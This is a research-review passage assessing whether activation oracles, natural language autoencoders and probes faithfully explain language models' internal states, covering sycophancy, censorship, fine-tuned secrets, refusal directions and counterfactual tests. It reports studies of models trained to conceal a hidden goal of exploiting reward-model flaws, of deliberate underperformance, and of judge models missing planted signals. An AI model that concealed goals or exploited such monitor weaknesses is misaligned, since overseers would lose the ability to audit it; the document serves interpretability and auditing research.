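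In another experiment, the verbalizer was trained on facts about a larger fantasy world of 200 people before it was trained to read activations. LatentQA then averaged 0.24 on people it had not seen, with up to ten possible answers per attribute. But it averaged 0.27 on names that only the verbalizer had been trained on, when the activations came from a plain Llama with no training on the fantasy world. Those activations could not have contained the facts, so the verbalizer presumably recovered the name from them and supplied the facts from its own training, which a faithful verbalizer would not do.

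The zeros on the fantasy version are harder to interpret because the activations may not have encoded the facts. The fantasy target recalled between 50% and 92% of each kind of attribute when asked directly. But it may not retrieve a character's country when the prompt is a statement like "My name is Gravos Brixuna" rather than a question about where he is from. In the larger fantasy world, linear probes trained on the activations scored only 0.18 to 0.38. A verbalizer cannot report facts that the activations don't encode, so the test may be partly responsible for the zeros.

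### Activation oracles on questions an auditor would ask

Activation oracles learn from more varied data than the verbalizers in that study, so they might do better. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026), a study from the MATS research training program, tested the oracles that Karvonen and colleagues had released for Alibaba's Qwen3 models by asking them questions about the models' reasoning. The researchers designed several of the tasks so that recovering the nearby text would not help.

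One task used 25 pairs of problems, each pair with a complete and an incomplete version. In one pair, the complete version gave the length and width of a swimming pool, and the incomplete one gave only its area. The model's reasoning showed visible confusion on the incomplete versions. The researchers picked 54 neutral fragments of its reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", gave the oracle the activations on those words, and asked whether the model was missing information.

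The oracle answered yes for 59% of complete problems and 78% of incomplete ones, but the model had also written different words in the two situations. The researchers reran the incomplete problems, forcing the model to write, at the point of measurement, exactly the words it had written for the complete ones. The oracle then answered yes in 57% of cases, and its answer matched the one for the complete problem in 53 of 54. It never named the missing information. Its answers depended on the words at that point and hardly at all on whether the model had the information it needed. The conclusion would be firmer if a probe had shown that the activations on those words encode that information is missing.

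Another task tested whether the oracle could detect sycophancy. The researchers found prompts where a hint about the user's preference reliably changed Qwen's answer, while Qwen's written reasoning justified the new answer without mentioning the user. They measured the oracle by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random sycophantic case above a random honest one, where 0.5 is guessing. With activations from the whole response, the oracle scored 0.60. A probe on the same activations scored 0.77, but the researchers tested it on its own training examples, so its score doesn't establish that the activations encode the user's influence. There were only ten cases of each kind.

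In an arithmetic test, the oracle had to predict the model's answer before the model had written anything. When asked whether the model was about to produce a number, the oracle replied "the number 10" for problems whose answers were −8369, 909, 2408 and 138. It also failed on 1 + 1, so the length of the expressions cannot explain every failure. On the longer problems, the model may not have worked out the answer yet, in which case its activations would not have contained an answer for the oracle to find.

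When the oracle could not answer, it was usually vague or confidently wrong. A judge model rated 49.4% of its answers across 77 probes as generic. An answer such as "The model is uncertain about its calculations" fits almost any mathematics problem. In one case, the target was working out how many ice cubes were left in a frying pan, and the oracle wrote that the target was considering the number of eggs laid by two hens.

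### Why did the model change its mind?

Reasoning models often stop and reconsider, typically with the word "Wait". If an activation oracle could correctly explain why, its explanation would come close to identifying a cause. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* collected 2,300 such moments from Qwen3-32B's reasoning where the preceding text did not make the reason obvious.

About 10% of the oracle's answers were both correct and specific. The researchers then discarded the cases in which an ordinary language model could give the reason from the preceding text, and about 5% remained. In a separate comparison, a language model got none of 181 cases right when given only the words under the probe, and 51 right when also given the user's prompt.

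To find out what the remaining successes depended on, the researchers edited the earlier reasoning in cases the oracle had got right, so that the model would backtrack for a different reason. They left unchanged the words whose activations the oracle read. In one case, the model was checking that 17 × 23 = 391 by writing the product as (20 − 3)(20 + 3). Given only the activations on a full stop and "Wait", the oracle answered that the model was exploring algebraic identities. In the edited version, the model checked the last digit instead and wrote that this "only checks the units digit". The oracle then answered that the model was uncertain about the result "beyond the last digit".

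The new answer is right, but it paraphrases the sentence just before the probed words. The oracle updated correctly in eight of 15 edited cases, each time restating a keyword from immediately before the probed words. It kept its old answer in five cases and changed to a wrong one in two.

This is weaker evidence against the oracle than it may seem. When the model has just written that a check covers only the units digit, the text already contains its reason for continuing, so an oracle that had identified the reason would use the same words. The edits show that the oracle's answers follow the text, but not whether the oracle identifies the reason or just repeats the last phrase. Testing that would require cases in which the nearest keyword is not the reason.

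### Censored topics

The same researchers had found earlier that Qwen models have learned facts about politically sensitive subjects in China but give false answers about them or refuse to discuss them. An oracle that drew out those facts would be useful for auditing, but this oracle is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen, so it could produce them from its own weights rather than from the activations.

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* compared three setups on prompts about Falun Gong, Tiananmen Square and the Uyghur detention camps, with three trials per topic. The oracle with activations detected censorship in five of nine trials, as did an ordinary copy of Qwen that read the transcript. The oracle without activations detected it in seven. Nine trials are too few to rank the setups, but the results give no sign that the activations helped. The researchers suspect that training a copy of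 Qwen to answer questions about hidden information partly undoes its censorship, which would make the oracle more likely to disclose such information than the model it is supposed to explain.

### Where oracles did pick up a signal

The best result in *Current activation oracles are hard to use* came from a steering experiment that added a "pirate" vector to Qwen's activations, so weakly that Qwen's reply hardly changed. A language model that read the reply found no sign of pirates, but the oracle described Qwen as "contemplating the mysteries of the sea". Neither confound can explain this, because the text contained no mention of pirates to recover and gave the oracle no basis for guessing the concept.

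On four-option questions about why the model was backtracking, the oracle answered 66% correctly, against 47% for a language model that was given only words such as ". Wait". There were 15 questions, so the oracle got three more right. The comparison also favors the oracle, because an activation on "Wait" carries information about all the earlier reasoning, and the language model had none of it.

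The oracle also predicted the words just before and after a probed stretch of reasoning better than a language model did. Its lead was largest on the earlier words, where its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 0.45, against 0.20 for the language model. Predicting earlier words is text inversion, so this result mainly confirms that oracles are good at inverting text.

### Secrets that fine-tuning put into a model

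Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models that had learned a secret through fine-tuning. They trained each oracle on the original model and then applied it, unchanged, to the fine-tuned copy, so the oracle's own weights should not contain the secret.

In one set of tests, each of 20 Gemma models had learned to hint at a different word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The researchers demanded the word from each model, collected activations while it avoided answering, and then asked the oracle for the word. The oracle was right only 21% of the time, but the best earlier method with access to the model's internals was right 4% of the time. Text inversion can't explain the oracle's result, because the word was not in the prompt. A generic answer can't explain it either, because an oracle that always made the same guess could be right for only one model in 20, or 5%.

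The same reasoning applies to a test in which a model had learned the user's gender but denied knowing it, except that a blind guess is right about half the time. An oracle trained only on system-prompt questions scored 91% at its best learning rate but 65% at its second best, so a single good score is weak evidence.

In another test, a Llama model received a hidden instruction in base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters and digits. The oracle recovered the instruction in 59% of cases, compared with 52% for the best earlier internal method. Karvonen and colleagues say that none of these secrets can be recovered from the prompt alone. But anyone can decode base64, and large language models often can too. The oracle might recover the encoded string and decode it itself, so text inversion remains a possible explanation.

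The cleanest control for text inversion used the difference between two models' activations. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad financial, medical or sporting advice mixed with ordinary chat, then gave the original and fine-tuned models the same harmless request for a joke. They gave the oracle only the difference in activations, which removes most of what the request contributes. An auditing agent that used the oracle's descriptions scored about 2 out of 5, which means it identified the subject of the fine-tuning but would have scored higher if it had noticed that the advice was bad. The score also depends partly on the agent, a separate language model that could question both models.

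The researchers also rebuilt the shuffled version of PersonaQA, with 100 people. Accuracy on the open models rose from about 5% for an untrained verbalizer to about 14% for the full oracle. Accuracy on Claude Haiku 3.5 was 35%, but it differed little between oracle training mixtures. Shuffling makes stereotypes useless and the prompt contains only a name, so the improvement on the open models probably reflects facts that the target model learned. This modest improvement also suggests that Li and colleagues' scores were near zero partly because the verbalizers they tested had narrower training.

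Results from fine-tuned models may not carry over to ordinary ones. Narrow fine-tuning can leave a constant trace in a model's activations, even on unrelated text, and *Current activation oracles are hard to use* compares this to adding a steering vector. Karvonen and colleagues tried to weaken the trace by making ordinary chat 90% of the training data for the secret-word and gender models. Still, both groups' clearest successes involve something constantly present that researchers had added to the model: a pirate vector, a secret word, a habit of giving financial advice. Explanations fail most clearly on states that arise during one piece of reasoning, which are the states one needs to know about to explain a particular answer.

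### Controls that a test needs

The conference version of the oracle study, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), proposes that every evaluation include a run without activations and tasks where text inversion cannot help. Three comparisons would detect most of the failures above.

- **No activation.** The verbalizer gets the same question with nothing inserted. If it does as well, as on the censored topics, its answers come from its own knowledge or from the wording of the question.
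- **Shuffled activation.** The verbalizer gets an activation from a different case. If the answers score as well as before, they don't depend on the case at hand. "The number 10" would be exposed at once. To catch generic explanations, the borrowed activation should come from a case with the same output, such as another refusal.
- **Prompt text only.** An ordinary language model gets the question and all the text that the target had read by that point, not just the few words under the probe. If the explanation concerns a response that the model has already written, the fair comparison is a transcript-only baseline, a judge that sees the prompt and the response but no activations or explanations.

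A verbalizer could pass the first two tests and still report nothing about the target's knowledge. If it recovers the name Mohammad Aziz from the activation but supplies Pakistan from its own knowledge, its score will still fall when the activation is removed or replaced with one for another person. Comparing it with an ordinary model that is given the text might reveal this, unless that model is too wordy or too cautious to answer, as Li and colleagues' baseline often was. It is safer to use cases where the target and the verbalizer would give different answers, as the shuffled PersonaQA does.

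Passing all of these tests would show that the activation encodes the information, but not that the model uses it. Karvonen and colleagues found a case where a model may encode information without using it. Their fine-tuned PersonaQA models correctly answered more than 80% of open questions, such as what Maria Silva's favorite sport is, but only about 55% of yes/no questions, such as whether her favorite sport is hockey, which is close to guessing. For Llama and Qwen, the oracle did better on these yes/no questions than the models whose activations it was reading. An explanation stating that the activation encodes Maria Silva's favorite sport could therefore be correct without showing why the model answered yes or no.

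## What have we learned when an explanation reports a refusal or a yes/no answer?

NLA explanations such as "the model is preparing a refusal" or "the model is answering a yes/no question" are often true, but each fits thousands of cases.

Denamganaï's measure of informativeness, the negative logarithm of the share of activations that an account is true of, helps to show how much is missing. Suppose 5% of activations come just before a refusal. "The model is preparing a refusal" then carries −log₂(0.05), or 4.3 bits, while an account that is true of only 0.01% of activations carries 13.3 bits.

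For example, the explanation "The model is preparing a refusal because it takes 'kill' for violence" would carry 13.3 bits if it were true of one refusal in 500, with 4.3 bits for the refusal and 9.0 bits for the reason. Anyone who has read the response already knows that the model refused, so they already have the 4.3 bits.

The other 9.0 bits don't necessarily describe a cause. "The model is refusing someone who writes about Python in lower case" might also be true of one refusal in 500 and would then carry the same 13.3 bits. But the model might still refuse if the user capitalized every sentence.

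An explanation has even less to report when the model gives a yes/no answer. If the model says yes to half of all yes/no questions, "about to answer yes" contains one more bit of information than "answering a yes/no question", and that bit is the answer.

Denamganaï also concludes that an overseer who reads both the transcript and the activations can do better than one who reads only the transcript, but only on claims that the transcript doesn't settle. Once a model has refused, the transcript shows that it refused. A report of a refusal can still be useful as a forecast before the model responds, or as a warning if the model then complies. Otherwise, an explanation is useful only for what it adds about why the model refused or agreed.

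### Did the user's opinion change the answer?

A model that agrees with a user may write the same words whether the user persuaded it or it already held that view. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed the outcome* (August 2026), Jai Sood tested whether NLA explanations can be used to distinguish these cases. Sood audited two released NLAs, one for a Qwen model and one for a Gemma model, but lacked the hardware to run the larger NLAs for models with 27 and 70 billion parameters. The audit was published as a blog post, without peer review.

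The target model answered each question twice, once as written and once with an influence added to the prompt. It always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling could not account for a difference between the two answers. Sood labelled a trial "swayed" if the answer changed and the new answer was the option that the influence favored. If the model would have chosen that option anyway, or switched to some other option, the trial counted as unswayed. There were four influences:

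| Influence | What the prompt adds | Trials in which it moved Qwen | Trials in which it moved Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated opinion | A short biography of a user who agrees with a claim | 47% | 47% |
| Persona | A user such as "a 42-year-old teacher from Ohio", who names a preferred option | 19% | 7% |
| Social proof | A survey in which most people chose a certain option | 23% | 9% |
| Few-shot | Four other questions, all answered with the same letter | 12% | 6% |

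The stated opinions came from an existing sycophancy dataset. For the other three influences, Sood took 200 questions per run from a collection of cross-national opinion surveys. Questions with a correct answer would have given ambiguous results, because a model that changes its answer may have corrected its own mistake.

The NLA read the activation on the last token of the influenced prompt, before the model had written anything. Sood then trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs in the explanations and tested it on unseen questions. The classifier predicted the model's answer almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.992, and the direction of the influence fairly well, with 0.814. It reached only 0.601 when predicting whether the influence had changed the answer. As a control, Sood paired each explanation with the outcome of a different trial, and the score was about 0.5, which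 is chance level.

Even 0.601 may overstate what the explanations convey about the change. A swayed trial always ends on the option that the influence favored. If the model seldom chooses a certain option without pressure, then the choice of that option is already a clue that something pushed the model towards it. Sood therefore trained another classifier on the answer alone, and a linear probe on the activations that the NLA had read. These are the AUROCs for predicting whether a trial was swayed:

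| Source of the prediction | Persona | Social proof |
|---|---|---|
| NLA explanation | 0.601 | 0.577 |
| The model's answer alone | 0.616 | 0.579 |
| Linear probe | 0.683 | 0.859 |
| Linear probe limited to one dimension | 0.490 | 0.765 |

Under both influences, the explanations were no better than the bare answer at predicting whether the model had been swayed. The probe did better than either, so the activations held relevant information that the explanations left out. The evidence is strong for social proof, where a single dimension of the activation predicted swaying better than the whole explanation did. It is much weaker for the persona influence, where the probe did only modestly better and a single dimension did no better than chance.

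The probe could succeed even if the activation contained no record that the model's answer had changed. Whether a trial counts as swayed depends partly on the clean run, which is a separate computation, so the probe can only detect signs that tend to accompany a change. One might be that the model has no settled answer to the question. A verbalizer that reported this sign faithfully would describe how easily the answer can be changed, and a reader would still have to guess whether the influence had changed it. Sood also points out that the comparison favors the probe, which was trained for exactly this task, while the NLA was not.

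The explanations did far better on the stated opinions, where the AUROC for swaying was between 0.829 and 0.920. Sood attributes the higher scores to easier data, which seems the likelier explanation. The dataset's 10,000 prompts are variations on only 32 claims, so each round of testing covered just six or seven new claims. Trials on different claims also shared much of their wording, which a word-based classifier can exploit, and the model was swayed far more often than on the survey questions. However, the experiment changed both the influence and the questions, so it can't rule out that NLAs are better at reporting when a stated opinion has changed an answer. The probe led by less than 0.1 here, so the explanations had not missed a large amount of information.

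Another of Sood's comparisons is more favorable to the explanations. In five of six runs, they predicted swaying better than the question's text did, by 0.105 to 0.180. The exception was social proof with the Qwen model, where the question alone scored 0.614 and the explanation 0.577. So the explanations usually contain information that the question doesn't. An obvious candidate is the model's answer, which they reveal almost perfectly and which itself helps predict swaying.

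### A judge that missed a planted word

A classifier that counts words can't follow an argument, so it could miss when an explanation makes clear that the model leaned towards one option until it took account of the user's view. Researchers who grade explanations usually ask a language model to read them instead. Sood tried this too, but tested the language model's judgments before relying on them.

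The judge saw 40 pairs of explanations from the stated-opinion trials. Each pair had one explanation from a swayed trial and one from an unswayed trial with the same answer, and the judge had to identify the swayed one. It did very well when Sood added a sentence naming the influence to the swayed explanation. Its accuracy fell when it received only a list of words that were useful to the classifier, and fell further with no help.

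Sood then added a word to every swayed explanation and to no unswayed one. The word never occurs naturally in these explanations, so anyone who noticed the pattern could have scored 100%, while guessing would give 50%. The judge scored 43.0% on the Qwen explanations and 70.5% on the Gemma explanations. Sood concluded that a judge's failure to find a report of influence is not evidence that the explanation lacks one, and dropped the judge from the rest of the audit.

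The planted word may have been an unfair test. The classifier learned from labelled examples which words go with swaying, whereas the judge was shown two explanations at a time. It could have detected the strange word without having any basis for connecting it with a changed answer. Sood acknowledges that the setup, rather than a general weakness of judges, may explain the result. The less artificial comparisons already support the practical conclusion, because they show that the judge needed a plain statement to do well.

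Denamganaï's check on a different judge, which decided whether two accounts had the same meaning, leaves a similar gap. The judge recognized identical accounts as the same 97.5% of the time and heavily altered ones as different every time. But when a model had rewritten an account to falsify a single claim, the judge found a change of meaning only 48% of the time, compared with 75% when the rewrite was meant to falsify four. Some of those rewrites had probably failed to change the meaning, and the judge may have missed changes in others, but we can't tell from its high scores on the easy pairs how often each happened.

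This affects how much weight to give the other results that rely on judge models. The finding that only 0.6% of NLA explanations explicitly name a known cause is fairly reliable, because an explicit causal statement is like the sentence Sood added, which the judge could find. A judge's conclusion that an explanation contains no hint of a cause would be much less reliable.

### Would naming the change help the reconstructor?

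The explanations omit swaying. If the activations contain information about it, the verbalizer might be able to report that information but fail to do so, in which case a different prompt could draw it out. Alternatively, training may never have rewarded the verbalizer for reporting it.

Sood used the reconstructor to decide between these possibilities. For each of 200 explanations from the stated-opinion trials, the reconstructor rebuilt the activation from the original text and from three versions with a sentence added at the end. The added sentence correctly stated whether the user's opinion had moved the model, stated the opposite, or was about something unrelated. If this fact helped identify the activation, the version with the true sentence should have given the best reconstruction.

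Reconstruction was no better with the true sentence about influence than with the false one, and the differences were not statistically significant for either NLA. Both sentences made reconstruction worse than the unrelated sentence did, so the added text did affect the reconstructor's output. Sood infers that training never rewarded the verbalizer for reporting whether an influence had worked, and that no prompt should be able to recover this information from an NLA trained this way.

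The inference about rewards fits the lineup experiment, in which falsifying one claim barely changed the reconstruction. The claim that no prompt could work is too strong. Sood tried one pair of sentences, at the end of an explanation, where an NLA normally describes the final token. In at least one released NLA, the reconstruction depends heavily on that description. Any new last sentence may disturb the reconstruction, which could have hidden a small benefit from the true sentence. A verbalizer may also mention something without being rewarded for it, because it learned to do so during the warm start.

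A different training objective might produce different results. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained a verbalizer to predict the target model's behavior. An encoder compresses the activations into a short list of concepts, and a decoder answers questions using only that list. They report that it can reveal when a model used hints that its output doesn't mention. Predicting behavior is closer to what an auditor needs than rebuilding a vector, though a decoder could still predict an answer correctly from a feature that only correlates with the cause. Sood suggests adding a reward to NLA training for reporting the change, and repeating the audit with verbalizers that answer questions.

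### One label for many kinds of refusal

"The model is refusing" would describe an internal state fairly completely if every refusal involved the same state. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues argued that this is close to true. They found a single direction in activation space that strongly affected refusals. Removing it made models less likely to refuse harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

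*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of cases, using eleven sets of prompts that models refuse for different reasons. Some ask for help with a crime, and others ask for professional advice, presuppose that the model has a body, or leave out information needed for an answer. One set contains harmless requests that models refuse by mistake. For each set, the researchers averaged the activations just before the response across 32 prompts, then subtracted the same average for 32 ordinary prompts to get a refusal direction for that set.

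In Gemma-2-9B, the eleven directions were clearly different. The cosine similarity between pairs of them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, and for some pairs it was close to 0. Directions for safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled the directions for missing information or missing abilities.

Yet adding any of these directions had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused. The researchers tested each direction on 200 prompts, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of those it should refuse and half of those it should answer. After steering, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the prompts it should refuse and 93% to 100% of those it should answer. Results were similar on Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B, except that the direction for incomplete requests had a weaker effect on Llama and barely changed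 Qwen's refusal rate. At these steering strengths, a model refuses almost everything, so refusal rates would show little difference between the directions even if their effects differed in other ways.

The directions did differ in the refusals they produced. With the direction for incomplete requests, the model gave short expressions of confusion. With the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, it emphasized that it was not human. Directions from the safety sets led it to cite harm or illegality. The experimenters caused all of these refusals by adding a vector, so the reason the model gave did not have to match anything in the request. Even if a verbalizer had perfectly predicted the wording, including the stated reason, readers would not have learned what triggered the refusal.

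Joad and colleagues also removed directions and counted how many normally refused prompts the models stopped refusing. Removing the direction computed from a single set usually changed fewer than a quarter of the refusals. Removing one direction computed from a mixture of all eleven sets changed 87.1% of them in Qwen, 69.5% in Llama and 81.1% in Gemma. The refusals therefore seem to share a large component that no single set captures well. The researchers also write that removing the safety direction made safety refusals collapse while 30% to 50% of the other kinds remained. This is hard to reconcile with the pooled test, where removing the same direction changed only 1.8% to 14.1% of refusals. Both results are still evidence that the safety direction does not produce all refusals.

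To see what the directions share, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into a small number of active components drawn from a large dictionary. Some components were active across many kinds of refusal, while others appeared in only one or a few, such as a component for terse replies like "I don't understand". When a language model labelled the components in English, it described several of the shared ones in terms of harm when the examples came from one dataset and in terms of the model's abilities when they came from another. The English label for the same component can therefore depend on which examples the labeller saw.

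Joad and colleagues say they use these interventions to test whether a direction is relevant to refusal, not to establish that it mediates the behavior. They also read only the token just before the response. Other groups' work suggests that models have separate directions for recognizing harm and for refusing, and that recognition may occur at earlier tokens and layers. An NLA that reads the last token of the prompt might therefore describe the refusal correctly even though the information about what triggered it is stored elsewhere.

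### Refusing because the model does not know

Models also decline questions that they can't answer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) describes a model for which it would be misleading to explain such a refusal as "the model is refusing because it does not know", even though that explanation sounds plausible and is more specific than "the model is refusing".

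Kazei put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B. It answered 235 correctly, gave wrong answers to 402 and refused 147. All 147 refusals were for questions about events after its training data ended. The model also failed about two thirds of the obscure questions about earlier events, such as who won the Oscar for best actor at the 1968 ceremony, but it guessed at those instead of refusing. Not knowing the answer therefore can't explain why it refused some questions and guessed at others. Kazei infers that the model was reacting to signs that a question concerned recent events, usually a year. Such a sign was not enough by itself to produce a refusal, because the model also gave wrong answers to 246 of the recent questions.

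A linear probe on the last token of the prompt could predict whether a refusal or a wrong answer was coming. It was more accurate than the best classifier that used features of the question, by 7.4 percentage points for one model and 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B. For Llama 3.2 3B, the lead of 2.2 points was within the noise. In the first two models, then, an activation can help predict refusal beyond what those features predict.

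Kazei next used steering to find out what the signal does, pushing the activation on the last prompt token towards refusal for 30 questions that Qwen had answered wrongly. When the push was slightly smaller than the activation itself, 97% of the responses began with a typical refusal opening, such as "As of", but only 30% were refusals. In the rest, Qwen went on to give an answer. Writing the opening words into the response without changing the activation also led to a refusal about a third of the time. When Kazei applied the strongest push to questions that Qwen had answered correctly, every response began like a refusal, but 53% still contained the right answer.

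The direction therefore controls how the response begins, and the usual course of text generation seems to determine the rest. An explanation that reads "the model is preparing a refusal" could reflect little more than a prediction that the next word is "As". The explanation would normally be right about the refusal, because in unmodified runs that opening usually leads to one. But a reader who concluded that the model had judged its own knowledge insufficient would be going beyond what the explanation says. Pushing in the opposite direction turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers, which also suggests that the state was not suppressing facts the model knew.

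An explanation that reports a refusal can correspond to opposite mechanisms in different models. In Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 2, other researchers found that the model declines to answer by default and that features for familiar names suppress this default. Qwen3-1.7B appears to attempt an answer by default. It has components specific to refusal, but Kazei found none that marks a wrong guess. A refusal in Claude may therefore mean that the model failed to recognize a name, while a refusal in Qwen may mean that something in the question triggered it. Kazei did not test whether the direction for these refusals matches the one for safety refusals.

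Leaving a conversation also looks like refusal from outside, and some people have taken it as a possible sign of discomfort. *What Drives LLM Bail* examines models that can end a chat. Steering a single component of a sparse autoencoder changed how often the model left but hardly affected refusals. Steering with a refusal vector, adjusted to remove its overlap with that component, changed refusals but hardly affected how often the model left. The component represented formal explanatory language, not distress. Asking the model to explain its choice more than doubled the rate at which it left, and forbidding an explanation halved it. "The model is uncomfortable and wants to leave" would have been a fluent and specific explanation, but these results count against it.

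### Explanations of refusals and of answers about the model itself

No published controlled study seems to have tested whether NLAs or activation oracles correctly explain refusals or yes/no answers. Such a study would first establish what triggered each response and then check whether the explanation named it. Sood's audit comes closest, but it uses multiple-choice opinion questions and contains no refusals.

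The published examples are mostly anecdotal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked their activation oracles why an assistant had answered as it did, in cases designed to test whether models deliberately underperform on dangerous topics. In one case, about bypassing electronic locks, an oracle replied that users choose the name "C4YOURSELF" because it is memorable, which had nothing to do with the request. This answer is specific enough to rule out nearly every other case, so it would score very well on informativeness if it were true. The researchers find such inventions harder to recognize in oracles than in NLAs.

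Questions about the model's own states are even harder. If a user asks a model whether it is conscious and it answers no, an explanation such as "the model is denying that it is conscious" repeats the answer. That explanation would be true whether the denial reflected something the model represents about itself, a habit from training, or the way people usually write about computers.

Some researchers have tested such denials with classifiers instead of verbalizers. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience* (2026) put about 50 questions on consciousness and experience to Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The models consistently said that humans are conscious and that they themselves are not, and within the Qwen family the larger models denied it more confidently. Three kinds of classifier, trained to detect what a model believes and not just what it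 outputs, gave no clear evidence that the denials were untruthful. If the classifiers work for beliefs of this kind, the result bears on whether the denials conflict with the models' internal beliefs, but it doesn't show what produces the denials. A model could have learned from its training data both to represent the statement "I am not conscious" as true and to say it, without inspecting its own states.

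An explanation of a model's answer about itself is easier to assess when researchers have created the state the model is asked about. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied an NLA to a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit known flaws in the models that scored its responses, and to conceal this. The prompts included "What is your hidden goal?" The explanations mentioned those flaws more often as NLA training progressed, and the researchers could tell that the mentions were relevant because they knew what the model had learned. For an ordinary refusal or yes, they would first have to find the cause by changing the prompt and running the model again.

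## Can an explanation predict what would change the output?

An explanation that identifies the cause of an output should help a reader predict when the output would change. In 2023, Chen and colleagues turned this idea into a test called counterfactual simulatability. An observer reads an explanation of what a model did on one input, then predicts what the model would do on an altered input. The explanation is good if it improves the observer's predictions.

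Generic explanations are bad at predicting what would change the output. In the imagined case of the user who asks how to kill a frozen Python process, "the model is refusing" doesn't help an observer predict whether the model would answer if the user replaced "kill" with "stop". "The model takes 'kill' for violence" does help if it is true, but if it is false it may do more harm than the generic explanation, because the observer will confidently make a wrong prediction.

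The test requires only running the model on the altered input, so nobody needs to know the true cause in advance. It does not show where in the model the cause had its effect. An observer can often predict the outcome from the transcript alone, so an explanation should get credit only for how much it improves those predictions.

### How CHIVE looks for causes

In most earlier tests of this kind, researchers planted a hint in the prompt, so they knew what might have influenced the answer. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen and colleagues instead look for causes that nobody planted, using an automated pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits).

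The target model first answers each prompt 30 times. Most prompts are real user conversations from WildChat. An investigator model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and rates how unexpected the behavior is. If the behavior is odd enough and occurs in at least 30% of responses, the investigator writes a yes/no question to detect it in a single response, such as whether the response misstates the range of a function. The question stays fixed so that rates from different experiments are comparable.

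The investigator next runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one, it edits the prompt, samples 30 new responses, and has another model answer the fixed question for each response. A judge model then scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation. The evaluation data includes only investigations that scored at least 8 out of 10.

A series of edits to the function with parameters named "max" and "min" helped identify what caused Gemma's error. One renaming of both parameters had almost eliminated the error, but Gemma still made it 57% of the time with "upper" and "lower" and 20% of the time with "range" and "offset". Replacing only "max" lowered the error rate to about 17%, so the error depended largely on the two names occurring together. The investigator also tested two other plausible causes. Removing all the surrounding code left the error rate at 93%, and adding a comment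 that explained the parameters lowered it only to 73%.

Karvonen and colleagues use the measured results as ground truth rather than the investigator's written explanation, which a model wrote and which may be partly wrong. They turn each experiment into a claim that a certain edit would change the rate of the behavior by at least 30 percentage points. They label the claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they discard the cases in between. The false claims are plausible because the investigator thought each edit was worth trying. For Gemma-3-27B, 1,294 claims remained after the researchers balanced true and false claims and filtered out vague mechanisms, results that did not reproduce, and edits that changed several things at once.

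### Three tools that did not improve the predictions

A predictor model then received the transcript and one of these claims, and gave the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the target's activations. With the activation oracle, it chose a stretch of the transcript and asked a question. With the NLA, it chose up to 32 tokens per call and received an explanation of the activation at each. The third tool, a sparse autoencoder, listed the 15 most active components at each chosen token, with a short English label for each.

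These are the AUROCs for the claims about Gemma, with three different predictors:

| Available to the predictor | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript for any predictor, and two of them made Gemini clearly worse. For Opus, Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of calls from 2 to 10 and the tokens per call from 16 to 64. The tools changed the AUROC by −0.012 to +0.004, and every 95% interval included zero. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 optimize the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, but this produced no improvement. The tools did not help with claims about Qwen3-8B either.

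Nobody knows how much a tool could improve on an AUROC of 0.81, since some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edited prompt. The researchers barred the tools from intervening on the prompt or the activations, because that would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor was supposed to predict.

### Naming the feature and the behavior, but not the link

Some of the NLA's explanations were useful. For the function with "max" and "min", one explanation included the phrase "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which helped the predictor conclude that the names caused the error. But the phrase only describes Gemma's misreading of the function, and it would fit just as well if the surrounding code had caused that misreading. The predictor had to infer the causal link, and both the names and the wrong range were already in the transcript.

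The 0.6% figure for explicit causal statements suggests that this was the usual pattern. The predictor might have chosen the wrong tokens, so Karvonen and colleagues also had a judge model check the explanations at every token, but the share rose only to 1.2%.

Weaker hints were more common. A second judge, which did not know which claims were true, found at least one explanation that supported the proposed cause for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. On their own, these hints predicted whether a claim was true with an AUROC of 0.60. The transcript-only predictor reached 0.77 on the same claims, and adding the hints improved its score by 0.001. The explanations therefore contain some information about causes, but almost all of it is also in the transcript.

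Reading the NLA explanations also made the predictor more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on claims where the edit mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on claims where it did not. It seems to have treated features that the explanations didn't mention as unimportant. This inference was correct in one of the researchers' examples and wrong in another.

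In the first case, a user asked Gemma for a small model to build a chatbot. Gemma recommended MiniLM, which cannot generate text. The claim was that Gemma would change its recommendation if the user added that the chatbot must respond in natural language. None of the explanations mentioned the difference between models that generate text and models that don't. The predictor lowered its probability for the claim from 0.50 to 0.25, which was correct because the edit did not change Gemma's recommendation.

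In the second example, Gemma had to write a script introduction for the headline "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected", and invented a story about the actor's secret charity work. Changing "Crew" to "Fans" removed the charity story. But the explanation at "Crew" mentioned only a 1960s television show, so the predictor wrongly lowered its probability that the change would remove the story from 0.34 to 0.20.

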